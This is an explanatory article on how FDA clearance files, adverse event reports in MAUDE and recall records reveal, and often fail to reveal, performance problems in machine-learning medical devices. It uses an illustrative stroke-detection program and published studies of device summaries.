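# What postmarket surveillance records reveal about failures of machine learning in medical devices

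## AI medical devices and the public records kept on them

Postmarket surveillance means gathering information about a medical device once it is on sale, to find problems that testing before sale did not reveal. It covers pacemakers, infusion pumps and a growing number of products that contain machine learning. In machine learning, developers fit a mathematical model to many past examples to produce the rules by which software turns an input (a scan, say) into an output (an alert), rather than writing those rules themselves. An AI-enabled device is a regulated medical device with at least one function that works this way. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these devices and publishes several kinds of record about them. Most research on how they fail in use relies on those records.

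### One device and its records

One example is a program that checks brain scans for strokes. It looks for large vessel occlusions, which are blockages in the brain's main arteries that doctors need to treat quickly. The program analyzes a copy of each CT angiogram, a scan that shows the arteries, and alerts a specialist if it detects a possible blockage, so the specialist can review that scan before the others. The events in this example are invented, but the test figures come from a real 2026 clearance file.

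The manufacturer first sends its test results to the FDA, and the FDA clears the program for sale. Innolitics, a consultancy for makers of medical software, reproduces the real file online. In that file, the program flagged 81.4 percent of the scans that showed a blockage (its sensitivity) and missed the blockage in the other 18.6 percent (false negatives). It correctly left 85.5 percent of the blockage-free scans unflagged (its specificity). The sensitivity figure is rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 71.6 to 89 percent.

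Other figures in the file are consistent with about one scan in ten showing a blockage. In 1,000 such scans, the program would flag about 81 of the 100 blockages, miss about 19 and raise about 130 false alarms. The FDA therefore cleared the program knowing that it would miss some, so a single miss in a hospital does not prove that the program is defective.

A hospital installs the program. A patient arrives with a blockage, and the program sends no alert. The radiologist reaches the scan an hour later in the ordinary queue, treatment starts late, and the patient suffers lasting damage. A doctor notices that the program should have flagged the scan, and the hospital tells the manufacturer. The manufacturer files an adverse event report with the FDA. These reports cover deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions in which a device may have played a part. The FDA adds the report to MAUDE (Manufacturer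 and User Facility Device Experience), its public database.

The manufacturer then finds that the latest version of its software mishandles images from one model of scanner, and sends its customers a corrected version. The FDA decides that the faulty version broke its rules and classifies the correction as a recall, although no hospital has sent anything back. The agency lists the recall in another public database. If the doctor had not noticed the missing alert, the clearance file might have been the last public record of the device.

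### What makes software a medical device

Broadly, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. According to *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a Congressional Research Service briefing (2026), the US Congress has excluded software for hospital administration, general wellness, keeping patient records, and storing or displaying certain data from that definition. It has also excluded some software that gives recommendations to health professionals, provided (among other conditions) that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A hospital can therefore use a good deal of AI that the FDA does not regulate as a device, and the device records are not designed to capture failures of that software.

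Some AI-enabled medical devices are standalone software, with no hardware of their own. Others are machines that include a learned component, such as an MRI scanner that uses a model to sharpen its images.

The FDA sorts all devices into three classes by risk. *FDA moves to reclassify CAD software to class II*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gives medical gloves as an example of Class I (low risk), CT and MRI scanners as examples of Class II (moderate risk), and stents as an example of Class III (high risk). Most AI-enabled devices are in Class II. The duty to report adverse events applies to every class, but the review before sale depends on the class and on whether a similar device already exists.

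Most Class II devices take the 510(k) route. The manufacturer has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate, in intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing. Technical differences are acceptable if they do not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) by IntuitionLabs, a life sciences advisory firm. The applicant usually needs no new clinical trial to get 510(k) clearance.

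The De Novo route is for devices of low to moderate risk that have no predicate. ContaCT, an early stroke-alert program, took this route. The copy of its file at Innolitics includes the condition that doctors must not rely on the program to make or confirm a diagnosis. Once the FDA has granted a De Novo request, later applicants can use the 510(k) route by naming that device as their predicate.

High-risk devices go through premarket approval (PMA), which requires clinical evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. The first AI-enabled device on the US market, a system for rechecking Pap smears called PAPNET, received PMA in 1995.

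In all of these routes, the FDA judges a device at one point in time. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA's scheme assumes a device will stay largely unchanged in use, but AI-enabled devices often change. A manufacturer that alters its device may need to file a new submission, unless the FDA has agreed in advance to a plan for that specific change.

### The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices

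The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorized through any of the three routes. The September 4, 2026 update has 1,614 entries, with decisions up to June 29. The list has 42 authorizations for the two decades to 2015 and 335 for 2025 alone.

Mesko (2026) broke down the September list in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Of the entries, 1,553 (96 percent) came through the 510(k) route, 40 through De Novo and 21 through PMA. Radiology accounts for 1,230 entries, or about 76 percent. Cardiovascular devices follow with 154 and neurology with 76, and no other specialty has more than 30. Mesko found no device on the list that uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.

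A study of the list to the end of 2025, which AuntMinnie reported in *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, also found that growth was concentrated in specialties that work with images. Many specialties that treat large numbers of Americans had few devices. Most evidence about failures in use will therefore concern imaging, and there will be little about other specialties.

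The entries also vary widely. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* lists stroke-alert programs, entire MRI scanners, surgical robots, a semen analyzer and an Apple feature that notifies users of possible hypertension. This complicates any count of machine learning failures, because a report about an MRI scanner may concern its table or cooling rather than a model.

On the same page the FDA warns that the list is "not a comprehensive resource". Its staff find devices mainly by searching public summaries and device classifications for AI-related terms, so they can miss a device whose summary does not mention AI. They also add devices late. The October 2023 list had 691 entries, but according to IntuitionLabs the September 2026 version has 807 for decisions over the same period. Several studies of device failures started from the list of 691, so they left out at least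 116 devices that the FDA had already authorized. Searches of the FDA's newer pages also need the term "Super Intelligence", which the FDA (2026) has used in place of "artificial intelligence" in new public documents since November 16, 2026, under an executive order.

### Three public records

A clearance summary is meant to explain to the public why the FDA allowed a device onto the market. It describes the device, its intended use, its predicate if it has one, and some of the testing. The FDA cautions that these summaries leave out most of what an application may contain. Kavishwar and Lotter (2026), in *FDA AI Search*, built a search engine for AI devices because the FDA's databases offered only limited data fields and summaries in PDFs that users could not search. For about 1 percent of devices, they found the whole submission, which the FDA had released under the Freedom of Information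 Act with trade secrets blacked out.

Adverse event reports are meant to alert the FDA and the manufacturer to something that may need investigating. They are most useful as an early warning of rare problems that a premarket test on a few hundred patients would be unlikely to catch. According to the FDA's 2022 letter to doctors about stroke software, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, manufacturers and facilities such as hospitals have legal duties to report, and others can report voluntarily through a program called MedWatch.

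The reports cannot show how often a device fails, because nobody records the denominator, the number of times people used the device. Ten reports could come from a hundred uses or from a million. A 2026 review, *From model failure to system harm*, found no estimate of AI-related harm in the literature that used a denominator. Babic and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that it is also unclear how well MAUDE, which the FDA built for medical devices in general, captures the problems typical of AI.

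Users can learn from recall entries which product needs correcting or removing, and why. The public database goes back to November 2002. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall* (2022) for CARA, a program that analyzes images of the retina, has the usual fields: the date the manufacturer acted, its reason, the cause as the FDA determined it, the software version and the number of copies in use. The manufacturer told its single affected customer, in California, to stop using version 4.7.2 because some of its AI features may have lacked FDA authorization. Only version 1.2.1 had clearance. The entry does not mention any misread images.

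The recall of DermaSensor, a device that helps physicians assess suspicious skin lesions, is closer to a performance failure. *FDA Recall #Z-0583-2026*, RecallCheck's copy of the October 2025 entry, states that the device was recalled because it might not meet its specifications, which could lead to incorrect results or late referrals. The entry lists 343 units, nine of them affected.

Researchers can connect the three records through the submission number, which the CARA recall entry includes, and the product code, a three-letter FDA code that groups devices of one type. For example, the definition of code MYN, which Innolitics reproduces in *MYN · Analyzer, Medical Image*, covers software that marks suspicious areas on an image for a clinician's attention and rules out its use for triage.

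### How a learned model can fail

The simplest failure is a wrong output on one case: the program misses a condition that is present (a false negative) or flags one that is absent (a false positive). Whether an output counts as wrong depends on the criteria used to judge it. In *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)*, researchers ran a Siemens program on 990 lung scans. It failed to detect relevant lesions in 23 cases and put six more in too low a risk category, which gave a sensitivity of 86 percent. When the researchers reclassified those 29 cases under newer criteria from 2025, they ultimately considered all of them negative. The program missed none of the cancers that doctors treated by the study's cutoff date.

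Poor input is another source of error. If a patient moves during the scan, or the dye reaches the arteries too late, the image can differ from anything in the training examples. Unless the developers have built in a quality check, the model still produces an output, which may look normal.

A model that performs exactly as tested can also do harm if people use it for something it was not built for. The FDA wrote its 2022 letter on stroke software after receiving reports that doctors might not know what the programs were for. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA says AI doesn't exclude LVO cases from radiologist review*, the agency stressed that the software only flags suspicious scans and cannot rule out a blockage. A program that misses 19 of every 100 blockages still moves the other 81 up the queue when a radiologist promptly reads every scan anyway. But if doctors treat the absence of an alert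 as an all-clear, the 19 patients it missed may go untreated.

Drift is a change over time in the patients, the data, or the link between data and disease. An unchanged model can become less accurate when a hospital buys new scanners or begins to serve an older population. The decline can be gradual, with no specific date of failure.

Some models produce a probability instead of a yes or no, and these probabilities can be poorly calibrated, meaning they do not match how often the predicted event happens. If a model gives 100 patients a 20 percent risk of sepsis, about 20 of them should develop it. If 40 do, the model may still rank patients in the right order, but doctors who act on the 20 percent figure will treat too few of them.

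A program can also perform well on average but poorly in a subgroup. Suppose its sensitivity is 95 percent in four-fifths of the patients who have a disease and 70 percent in the remaining fifth. Its overall sensitivity is 90 percent, and someone who sees only that figure cannot tell that the program is six times as likely to miss the disease in a patient from the smaller group.

Some software faults in AI-enabled devices are not faults of the model. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a study of the 691 devices on the 2023 list, includes recalls in which software lost scans or sent them to multiple patients.

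Some of these failures are easier to notice than others. A doctor who reads the scan can recognize a missed blockage, but no doctor can tell from one patient that a program's sensitivity has fallen from 90 to 80 percent, or that a stated risk of 20 percent should have been 40. MAUDE is a passive reporting system, so it records a problem only if someone notices and reports it, even where the law requires a report. Active monitoring means measuring performance on a defined set of cases whether or not anyone complains. For example, a hospital could compare the stroke program's output with the radiologists' final readings for every scan in a given month. It could then divide the number of missed blockages by the total number of blockages to get the miss rate.

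## What clearance files show about testing before sale

A hospital that calculates a miss rate for its stroke program needs an earlier figure to compare it with, and the obvious choice is the result of the manufacturer's own test before sale. The clearance file is the main place for people outside the company to look for that result, but many files don't include it. One reason is that most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices have only had to show that their device is equivalent to an older one.

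### How a manufacturer argues equivalence

FDA reviewers decide on a 510(k) application by answering a series of questions set out in the agency's guidance, *The 510(k) Program* (2014). They check that the predicate is legally on the market and that the new device has the same intended use, meaning the same general purpose. Then they compare the technology. If it is the same, they clear the device. If a difference raises new questions of safety and effectiveness, the manufacturer has to try the De Novo or PMA route. If the differences raise no such questions, reviewers examine the manufacturer's test methods and decide whether the results show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

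A question counts as new if it did not apply to the predicate and points to a significant concern. The guidance gives the example of a laser for dissecting embryos, with a mechanical tool as its predicate. The laser fails because its heat could harm the embryo, a concern that did not apply to the mechanical tool. The FDA says it rarely rejects a device at this step.

An AI-enabled device can pass the same steps with a predicate that has no AI. Suppose a cleared program calculates the volume of a heart chamber after a technician traces its outline on an ultrasound image, and a new program uses a learned model to trace the outline. The intended use is the same because both programs measure the chamber. The technology is different, but the main safety question for both is whether the volume is accurate. The manufacturer can therefore test the model's measurements against those of experts and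 argue that the two programs are equivalent. But a learned model can also fail where a technician would not, for example on images from a make of scanner missing from its training data. The FDA can ask for evidence about such failures, but the predicate's history contains none.

US law limits how much evidence the FDA can demand. When a device's technology differs from that of the device it is compared with, the agency may request only the minimum it needs to decide whether the two are equivalent, and it must consider the least burdensome way of providing it. Reviewers start with the description of the device, move on to laboratory tests if the description is not enough, and generally ask for clinical data last. In 2014 the FDA was requesting clinical data for fewer than 10 percent of the 510(k) applications in its Office of Device Evaluation. That figure is a poor guide to AI-enabled devices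 because it excludes radiology, which a separate office handled. FDA guidance lists a change in how software analyzes a patient's anatomy among the cases that may call for testing on patients.

### Chains of predicates

Each cleared device can become the predicate for a later one, so clearances form chains. The FDA compares a new device with its immediate predicate and relies partly on its own earlier finding that the predicate was safe and effective. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, the predicate also determines the new device's classification and its special controls, which are requirements specific to one type of device.

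Any legally marketed Class I or II device can serve as a predicate unless the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it to be adulterated or misbranded. A device that its manufacturer recalled voluntarily is still eligible, according to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025).

Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, traced the predicates of devices that the FDA authorized in 2024. They identified a main predicate for 155 of the 159 devices that took the 510(k) route. The median time since a predicate's clearance was 2.2 years, and the oldest predicate dated from 2006. The 155 devices relied on 141 different predicates, and 50 of those (35 percent) appeared to have no machine learning. The true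 number may be somewhat lower, because the researchers counted a predicate as having machine learning only if it was on the FDA's list of such devices, which is incomplete.

Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, found a similar share, more than a third, among devices cleared from 2019 to 2021. They also found that the AI's task often changed from one device to the next in a chain, especially in radiology, and considered this a safety concern. Evidence that one program can measure an organ is little help in judging whether its successor can detect a tumor there.

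*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* also raises the risk that small losses in performance could build up along a chain of predicates. If five successive programs were each two percentage points less sensitive than their predicate, a test on a few hundred patients would probably not detect any single drop, but the fifth program would be ten points less sensitive than the original device. None of these three studies measured whether performance has declined in this way.

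### What a summary has to contain

The manufacturer writes the 510(k) summary, and the FDA says it intends to check the summary for accuracy and completeness. The summary must give a basic description of the device and compare its technology with its predicate's. If the FDA relied on performance data, the summary must also briefly discuss the tests and, where applicable, describe the people in any clinical test.

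In its 2014 guidance, the FDA recommends more detail, including the type of study, where it took place and how many patients remained at each stage. These recommendations are not binding, and they do not include reporting results separately by sex, age or race. A manufacturer can file a short statement instead of a summary, although the FDA encourages summaries.

The public summary leaves out much of the application, so if it doesn't mention a test, the manufacturer may not have done the test, or may have done it and left it out of the summary.

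### What researchers found in the summaries

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the public summaries of the 691 devices on the FDA's 2023 list, of which 668 (96.7 percent) had come through the 510(k) route. Study design was missing from 323 summaries (46.7 percent) and demographic data from 660 (95.5 percent). Six devices had results from a randomized trial, in which chance decides which patients get the device. Three had results on patient outcomes, such as survival. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) also found three such devices, in a much longer list.

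The tests were mostly modest in the summaries that gave details. The median sample size was 300 participants in the 323 summaries that reported one, and the median number of sites was four in the 127 that reported it. Of the 305 that stated when the data were collected, 252 described only retrospective data, meaning data that already existed when the study began.

The demographic figure probably understates how many summaries reported demographic data. The researchers counted 31 summaries with such data, and all 31 gave the proportion of participants from racial or ethnic minorities. But the same study found separate results by sex for 49 devices, so the count of 31 seems to cover only racial and ethnic makeup.

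Windecker and colleagues reviewed 903 devices on the FDA's list by the end of August 2024 and distinguished studies that were not done from studies that were not reported. The public files of 505 devices (55.9 percent) included a clinical performance study. The files of another 218 (24.1 percent) stated that no such study had been done, and those of the remaining 180 (19.9 percent) did not specify. The true share with a clinical study is therefore between 56 and 76 percent. The 218 devices without one may still have gone through laboratory or software tests.

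Both studies report some percentages for subsets of devices, so the table shows their counts as shares of all the devices each study covered.

| Found in the public files | 691 devices, to July 2023 | 903 devices, to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | 368 (53%) | 246 (27%) |
| Retrospective study or data | 252 (36%) | 193 (21%) |
| Randomized trial | 6 (0.9%) | 12 (1.3%) |
| Sensitivity | 166 (24%) | 183 (20%) |

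Windecker and colleagues' longer list should include nearly all the devices in the 691-device study, but they found fewer with a stated design, so the two teams must have used different definitions. The largest category in the 691-device study was "comparative", with 149 devices, a category Windecker and colleagues did not use. This makes the figures for study design less reliable than they look. The two teams agree much more closely on how often sensitivity was reported, which is easier to recognize in a document.

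A sensitivity figure makes sense for a program that detects disease, but not for one that sharpens an MRI image or measures a heart chamber. Neither study shows how many detection programs lack the figure.

Reporting has improved in some respects. Almarie and colleagues found both sensitivity and specificity for 49 of the 168 devices authorized in 2024 (29 percent), data on sex for 73 (43 percent) and data on race or ethnicity for 26 (15 percent). In the 691-device study, assessments of demographic bias were more common among devices cleared since 2021 than among older ones (19.3 against 2.5 percent), but results from a safety assessment were less common (13.4 against 36.8 percent).

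### The case for light testing

A lack of trials is not necessarily a fault. Shapiro (2014), in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, argues that comparison with a predicate is the right approach for most medical devices. At the time, about 98 percent of devices that needed review before sale reached the US market that way. If the FDA already has good evidence about a type of device, a full demonstration for every new version would take time and might add little. Among the AI-enabled devices of 2024, the median review took 151 days by the 510(k) route and 372 days by De Novo.

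Stored data can also be a fair test of some programs. A locked model gives the same output for a scan no matter when the hospital took it, so a manufacturer can measure sensitivity on old scans with known diagnoses. A randomized trial can show whether patients do better when doctors have the program, but it may take years. That information may not be worth the delay for a tool that only measures a structure or changes the order in which a radiologist reads scans.

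Coleman (2025), in the policy institute paper *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, similarly argues that extra surveillance after sale should concentrate on devices that are both unpredictable and capable of meaningful harm, because some AI is predictable and some unpredictable AI poses little risk.

The FDA recently refused to exempt computer-aided detection software from 510(k) review, according to *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* (2026).

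The case for light testing is weaker when the test is small. If 30 people in a 300-person test have the disease and the program finds 27 of them, its sensitivity is 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 74 to 97 percent. Testing on old scans also can't show how doctors will react to the program's alerts, or how it will perform in hospitals unlike those that supplied the scans. Less testing before sale leaves more problems to find through surveillance.

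### Changing a model after clearance

Even a thorough test covers only one version of a model. According to *AEGIS* (2026), a proposal for governing medical AI after sale, models on the market are generally locked, which means they do not keep learning from new patients' data. Retraining a model normally requires a new submission to the FDA.

A manufacturer can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan. In its first application for the device, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, and the FDA authorizes them in advance.

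A plan has three parts. For the stroke program, the description of modifications might propose retraining on images from two more makes of scanner. The modification protocol would set out the data, the tests and the results the new version must achieve. The impact assessment would weigh the benefits and risks of the change. A plan does not permit a model to learn on its own, serve a new intended use or be replaced without restriction, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

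*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026) describes an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease. Under the update plan, the new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers made sure no patient's data appeared in both the training and test sets. They also had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one in any subgroup they checked.

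According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA proposed these plans in 2019, and Congress gave them a legal basis in 2022. The agency issued final guidance in December 2024 and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August. In the European Union, the AI Act already allows such plans, and a proposed reform would add them to medical device law. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) points out that the plans would cover only changes that a manufacturer can foresee when it applies.

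Few AI-enabled devices have a predetermined change control plan so far. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found one for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorized from 2023 to 2025 (5.4 percent). Almarie and colleagues reported a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7 percent), including 15 in radiology.

A third count supports the lower figure. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* identified 34 radiology AI devices with plans by April 2026. The FDA cleared 22 of them in 2025, which leaves at most 12 for 2024. The FDA's database did not match the individual summaries for nine of the 34, and such discrepancies may explain some of the difference between the counts.

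The same review found that the public summaries of these radiology devices did not describe continuous performance monitoring or give a drift threshold at which the manufacturer would retrain the model.

### Telling whether a model has got worse

Suppose a hospital checks 200 blockages and finds that the stroke program flagged 120 of them, or 60 percent, compared with 81.4 percent in the clearance file. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap, so the hospital has good reason to ask the manufacturer about it. If the program had flagged 150, or 75 percent, the manufacturer's test would be too small for the hospital to tell whether performance had dropped.

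Without a published sensitivity, even the result of 60 percent would be hard to interpret, because the program might have deteriorated or might never have done any better. Unless a hospital had measured the program when it was first installed, nobody outside the company could tell which.

Published baselines for subgroups are even rarer. Of the 505 devices with a clinical study in the review by Windecker and colleagues, 145 had information by sex and 117 by age. If a hospital finds that a program misses more disease in older patients, it usually cannot tell whether the weakness is new or was there from the start. The remedy may depend on which it is, because an original weakness calls for a warning to every customer or a better model, while a new one might come from a scanner the hospital installed.

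A useful baseline also includes a description of the test patients. Advanced disease is often easier to detect than early disease, so the same program can have lower sensitivity in a hospital with milder cases.

A change made under an authorized plan needs no new application and produces no new clearance summary, so the published baseline may describe a version that no hospital still uses. Customers depend on the manufacturer to tell them about the change. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), a news article on the study by Dabek and colleagues, reports that 74 percent of the authorized plans had a public description of how the manufacturer would notify users. Of those, 70 percent used changes to the labeling or instructions, and 30 percent used direct correspondence.

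## How a failure becomes an adverse event report

A hospital that suspects its stroke software is performing worse can investigate privately. A failure reaches MAUDE only if a staff member notices it, suspects the software, and tells the manufacturer or the FDA. If the manufacturer hears first, it has to decide whether the law requires a report.

Failures are harder to notice in software than in most hardware. A nurse can see that an infusion pump has stopped, but when software misses a blockage on a scan, the user gets no alert, just as if there were no blockage. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) warns manufacturers about this problem. According to Citeline's *MHRA Issues Guidance On Recognizing And Reporting Medtech Software Adverse Events*, the agency considers indirect harm the most likely result of a software incident. The late treatment in the stroke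 example was an indirect harm.

### Who has to report

Only some of the reports in MAUDE are voluntary. Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires manufacturers, importers and "device user facilities" to report certain events. These facilities include hospitals, nursing homes, outpatient diagnostic and treatment centers, and ambulatory surgical facilities. Health professionals and patients may report voluntarily, so in the stroke example the duty to report falls on the hospital, not on the doctor who noticed the problem.

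The FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* sets out where each report must go:

| Who reports | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | FDA | FDA | FDA |
| Importer | FDA and manufacturer | FDA and manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| User facility | FDA and manufacturer | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | No duty |
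| Health professional or patient | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

If a radiologist catches a missed blockage before it harms the patient, the hospital does not have to tell anyone. The manufacturer does not have to report the event until it learns of it.

An organization must report, even without proof, once it becomes aware of information that "reasonably suggests" that a device may have caused or contributed to the harm. A report is not an admission of fault, and the regulation lets a manufacturer deny responsibility in the same report.

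Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report. The limit is five working days if they need to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, according to MedTech Dive. A study of MAUDE reports on all kinds of devices, submitted between September 2019 and December 2022, found that more than a million, nearly 30 percent, were late or lacked valid dates (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). More than 400,000 arrived over six months after the manufacturer learned of the event, according to the BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.

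### The malfunction test

A patient's death or serious injury can be reportable even if the device was not defective. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* lists design, labeling and user error among the factors that can make such an event reportable. A report could therefore result from a doctor wrongly treating the absence of an alert as an all-clear.

If nobody was seriously hurt, the manufacturer must report a malfunction only if a recurrence, in that device or a similar one the company sells, would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. Suppose the stroke program crashes overnight and sends no alerts, but a radiologist happens to read every scan promptly. No patient is harmed, but another crash could easily delay someone's treatment, so the manufacturer should report the first. It would not have to report a misspelled word in the program's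 menu.

A single missed blockage is harder to classify. The FDA accepted some misses when it cleared the program, so the manufacturer might argue that this one was not a malfunction. Or it might reason that any miss could contribute to a serious injury if repeated, and report every one it hears about. The test works poorly here because it applies to a single event, while the program's quality depends on how often such events occur.

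*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* argues more broadly that the FDA's usual idea of a malfunction does not fit well with either drift or poor performance in a subgroup.

The British threshold for reporting is lower. Under the MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements*, a manufacturer must report an incident if a repeat "might" lead to death or a serious deterioration in health. The agency tells manufacturers to report when in doubt.

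### What a report contains

The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* lists the fields of a published report, including the type of event (death, serious injury or malfunction), its date, the device's brand name and product code, the reporter's occupation, and the patient's age and sex. One narrative describes the event, and the manufacturer can add its evaluation in another. Fields that the reporter leaves blank do not appear.

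Many of the fields suit physical products, such as those for the lot number, the expiration date, and whether the device was available for the manufacturer to examine. There is no separate field for the software version, the model's output, or the correct output. A reader can learn these only if someone wrote them elsewhere in the report, usually in a narrative.

The FDA removes trade secrets and personal details from the narratives before publishing them. Manufacturers can also file follow-up reports, and MAUDE adds the new text to the old. A researcher who downloads a report soon after the event may therefore miss the manufacturer's eventual explanation.

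### Problem codes

Whoever fills in the form also chooses codes for what went wrong with the device. The FDA's codes correspond to a shared terminology from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators. Its section on device problems has 27 broad categories, A01 to A27, with more specific terms beneath them.

The two categories that matter most for AI-enabled devices are A11, for software problems, and A23, for problems with how people use a device. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for all 27 categories in MAUDE reports and European field safety notices, which are manufacturers' public notices about corrective actions. Of 903 AI-enabled devices, 38 had at least one problem under A11, 31 under A23, and 26 under A09, which is for wrong or unexpected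 output. The same device could appear in several categories.

These codes do not distinguish faults in a machine learning model from other software faults. A11 covers both ordinary programs and AI systems, so a crash and a misread scan can both be filed under it. A missed blockage could also be filed under A09, or under A23 if the reporter blames the doctor for relying on the program.

None of the 100 most common problem terms in recent reports mentions AI or machine learning, according to FDA counts covering all devices from April 29 to August 27, 2026. "Computer Software Problem" appears 11,850 times and "Use of Device Problem" 6,989 times. In 15,295 instances, reporters chose a term meaning that no appropriate code was available.

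The FDA has refused reports without problem codes since 2022, according to *eMDR System Enhancements*, a page about its electronic reporting system. A report can still meet this requirement with an uninformative code. Regulators revise the terminology every year and have begun to give guidance on AI. A coding guide from the IMDRF (2026) includes a worked example of AI software failing on a chest X-ray.

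### Summary reports

Each event normally gets its own report, but the FDA's Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program lets some manufacturers combine several events in one report for certain malfunctions. Of the 903 devices that Ren and colleagues studied, 552 (61 percent) were eligible for the program, though their manufacturers did not necessarily use it.

A summary report has a field for the number of events it covers, so anyone who counts reports without checking that field will undercount events. The field can also be wrong. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a BMJ study of summary reports for all kinds of device. About 11 percent of them wrongly listed only one event, which hid nearly 12,000 events. In 38 percent, the manufacturer had chosen "insufficient information" as the device problem.

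In 2019, the FDA ended an older program in which manufacturers sent quarterly spreadsheets of incidents. Kenner writes that the agency kept allowing summary reporting through exemptions it never made public. The study did not analyze AI-enabled devices separately, so the size of the undercount for them is unknown.

### The new database

In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform meant to replace its separate databases for drugs, vaccines, devices and other products. The agency planned to replace MAUDE in May, but the move took longer. The FDA scheduled its electronic device reporting system to switch on July 27, after an outage of several days.

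The old database, MAUDE, did not shut down on schedule. Its public search page was still online on July 28, and the FDA continued to release device reports through its public data service, which it updated on October 20.

The change to AEMS mainly affects how the FDA stores and displays reports. The agency intends to publish them in real time, whereas MAUDE adds them monthly, shows only the last ten years and returns at most 500 results per search. Manufacturers still submit reports in the same format. The FDA warns that AEMS contains duplicate reports and that nobody has verified the information in them.

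### Finding the reports about AI

No field in a MAUDE report marks a device as AI-enabled. A researcher has to start with a list of such devices and search for each one, and every way of matching the devices to their reports has gaps.

The clearance number would be the most reliable link, because it identifies one submission to the FDA. MAUDE has a field for it, but few reports on AI-enabled devices include it. According to the FDA's *Device Adverse Event Overview*, only some reports include a unique device identifier, a code that manufacturers assign to each product, and nobody has validated the identifiers.

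Product codes are easier to search, but they group devices by function, whether or not the devices use machine learning. LLZ, the code for radiological image processing systems, covers both conventional imaging software and AI-enabled products. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* linked 11 reports under LLZ to AI-enabled devices. Someone searching by the code alone would also retrieve reports on conventional software and have to separate the two by hand.

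A narrower search by product code misses relevant devices. In *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, Ceross and Bergmann (2021) searched for standalone software using the 32 product codes with "software" in their names. They found 215 reports from 2015 to 2019, out of 5.1 million for all devices. Their search would have missed the code MYN, because its name is "Analyzer, Medical Image", and it also left out machines with a learned component.

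Most researchers therefore have to rely on names. One team searched MAUDE for reports from January 2015 to October 2021. It began by collecting lists of AI-enabled devices from seven journal articles and an American College of Radiology database, and had 508 candidates after removing duplicates.

They then searched for reports by each device's FDA submission number. Because few reports included one, they also searched by manufacturer and device name, keeping only events that happened after the device was authorized. Finally, they searched the MAUDE website by hand for products that consumers use at home, since a consumer may name the manufacturer but not the product.

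The lists were unreliable, so the team also checked that each device with a report used machine learning. They read the FDA documents and the manufacturer's marketing material, looking for terms such as "deep learning" or "neural network", and dropped the device if neither source mentioned such a method. This check removed five devices that had each returned more than 1,000 results, including one with 11,848. The team was left with 266 reports on 25 devices. Manufacturers filed 241 of these reports, user facilities filed 11, and only 14 were voluntary.

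This method still depends on the original lists, and a search by name can miss a report that misspells the product or uses an older brand name. Relying on what manufacturers say about their products may also exclude companies that do not advertise their use of machine learning.

Other teams have reached different totals. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, counting only devices with 510(k) clearance. Of those, 594 were about two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. The 266 reports from the search that began with 508 candidates include none on either type of product, so much of the gap between the two totals reflects which devices each team counted as AI-enabled. Ren and colleagues, who also matched by manufacturer and device name, found MAUDE reports for 52 of their 903 devices.

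## What the adverse event reports describe

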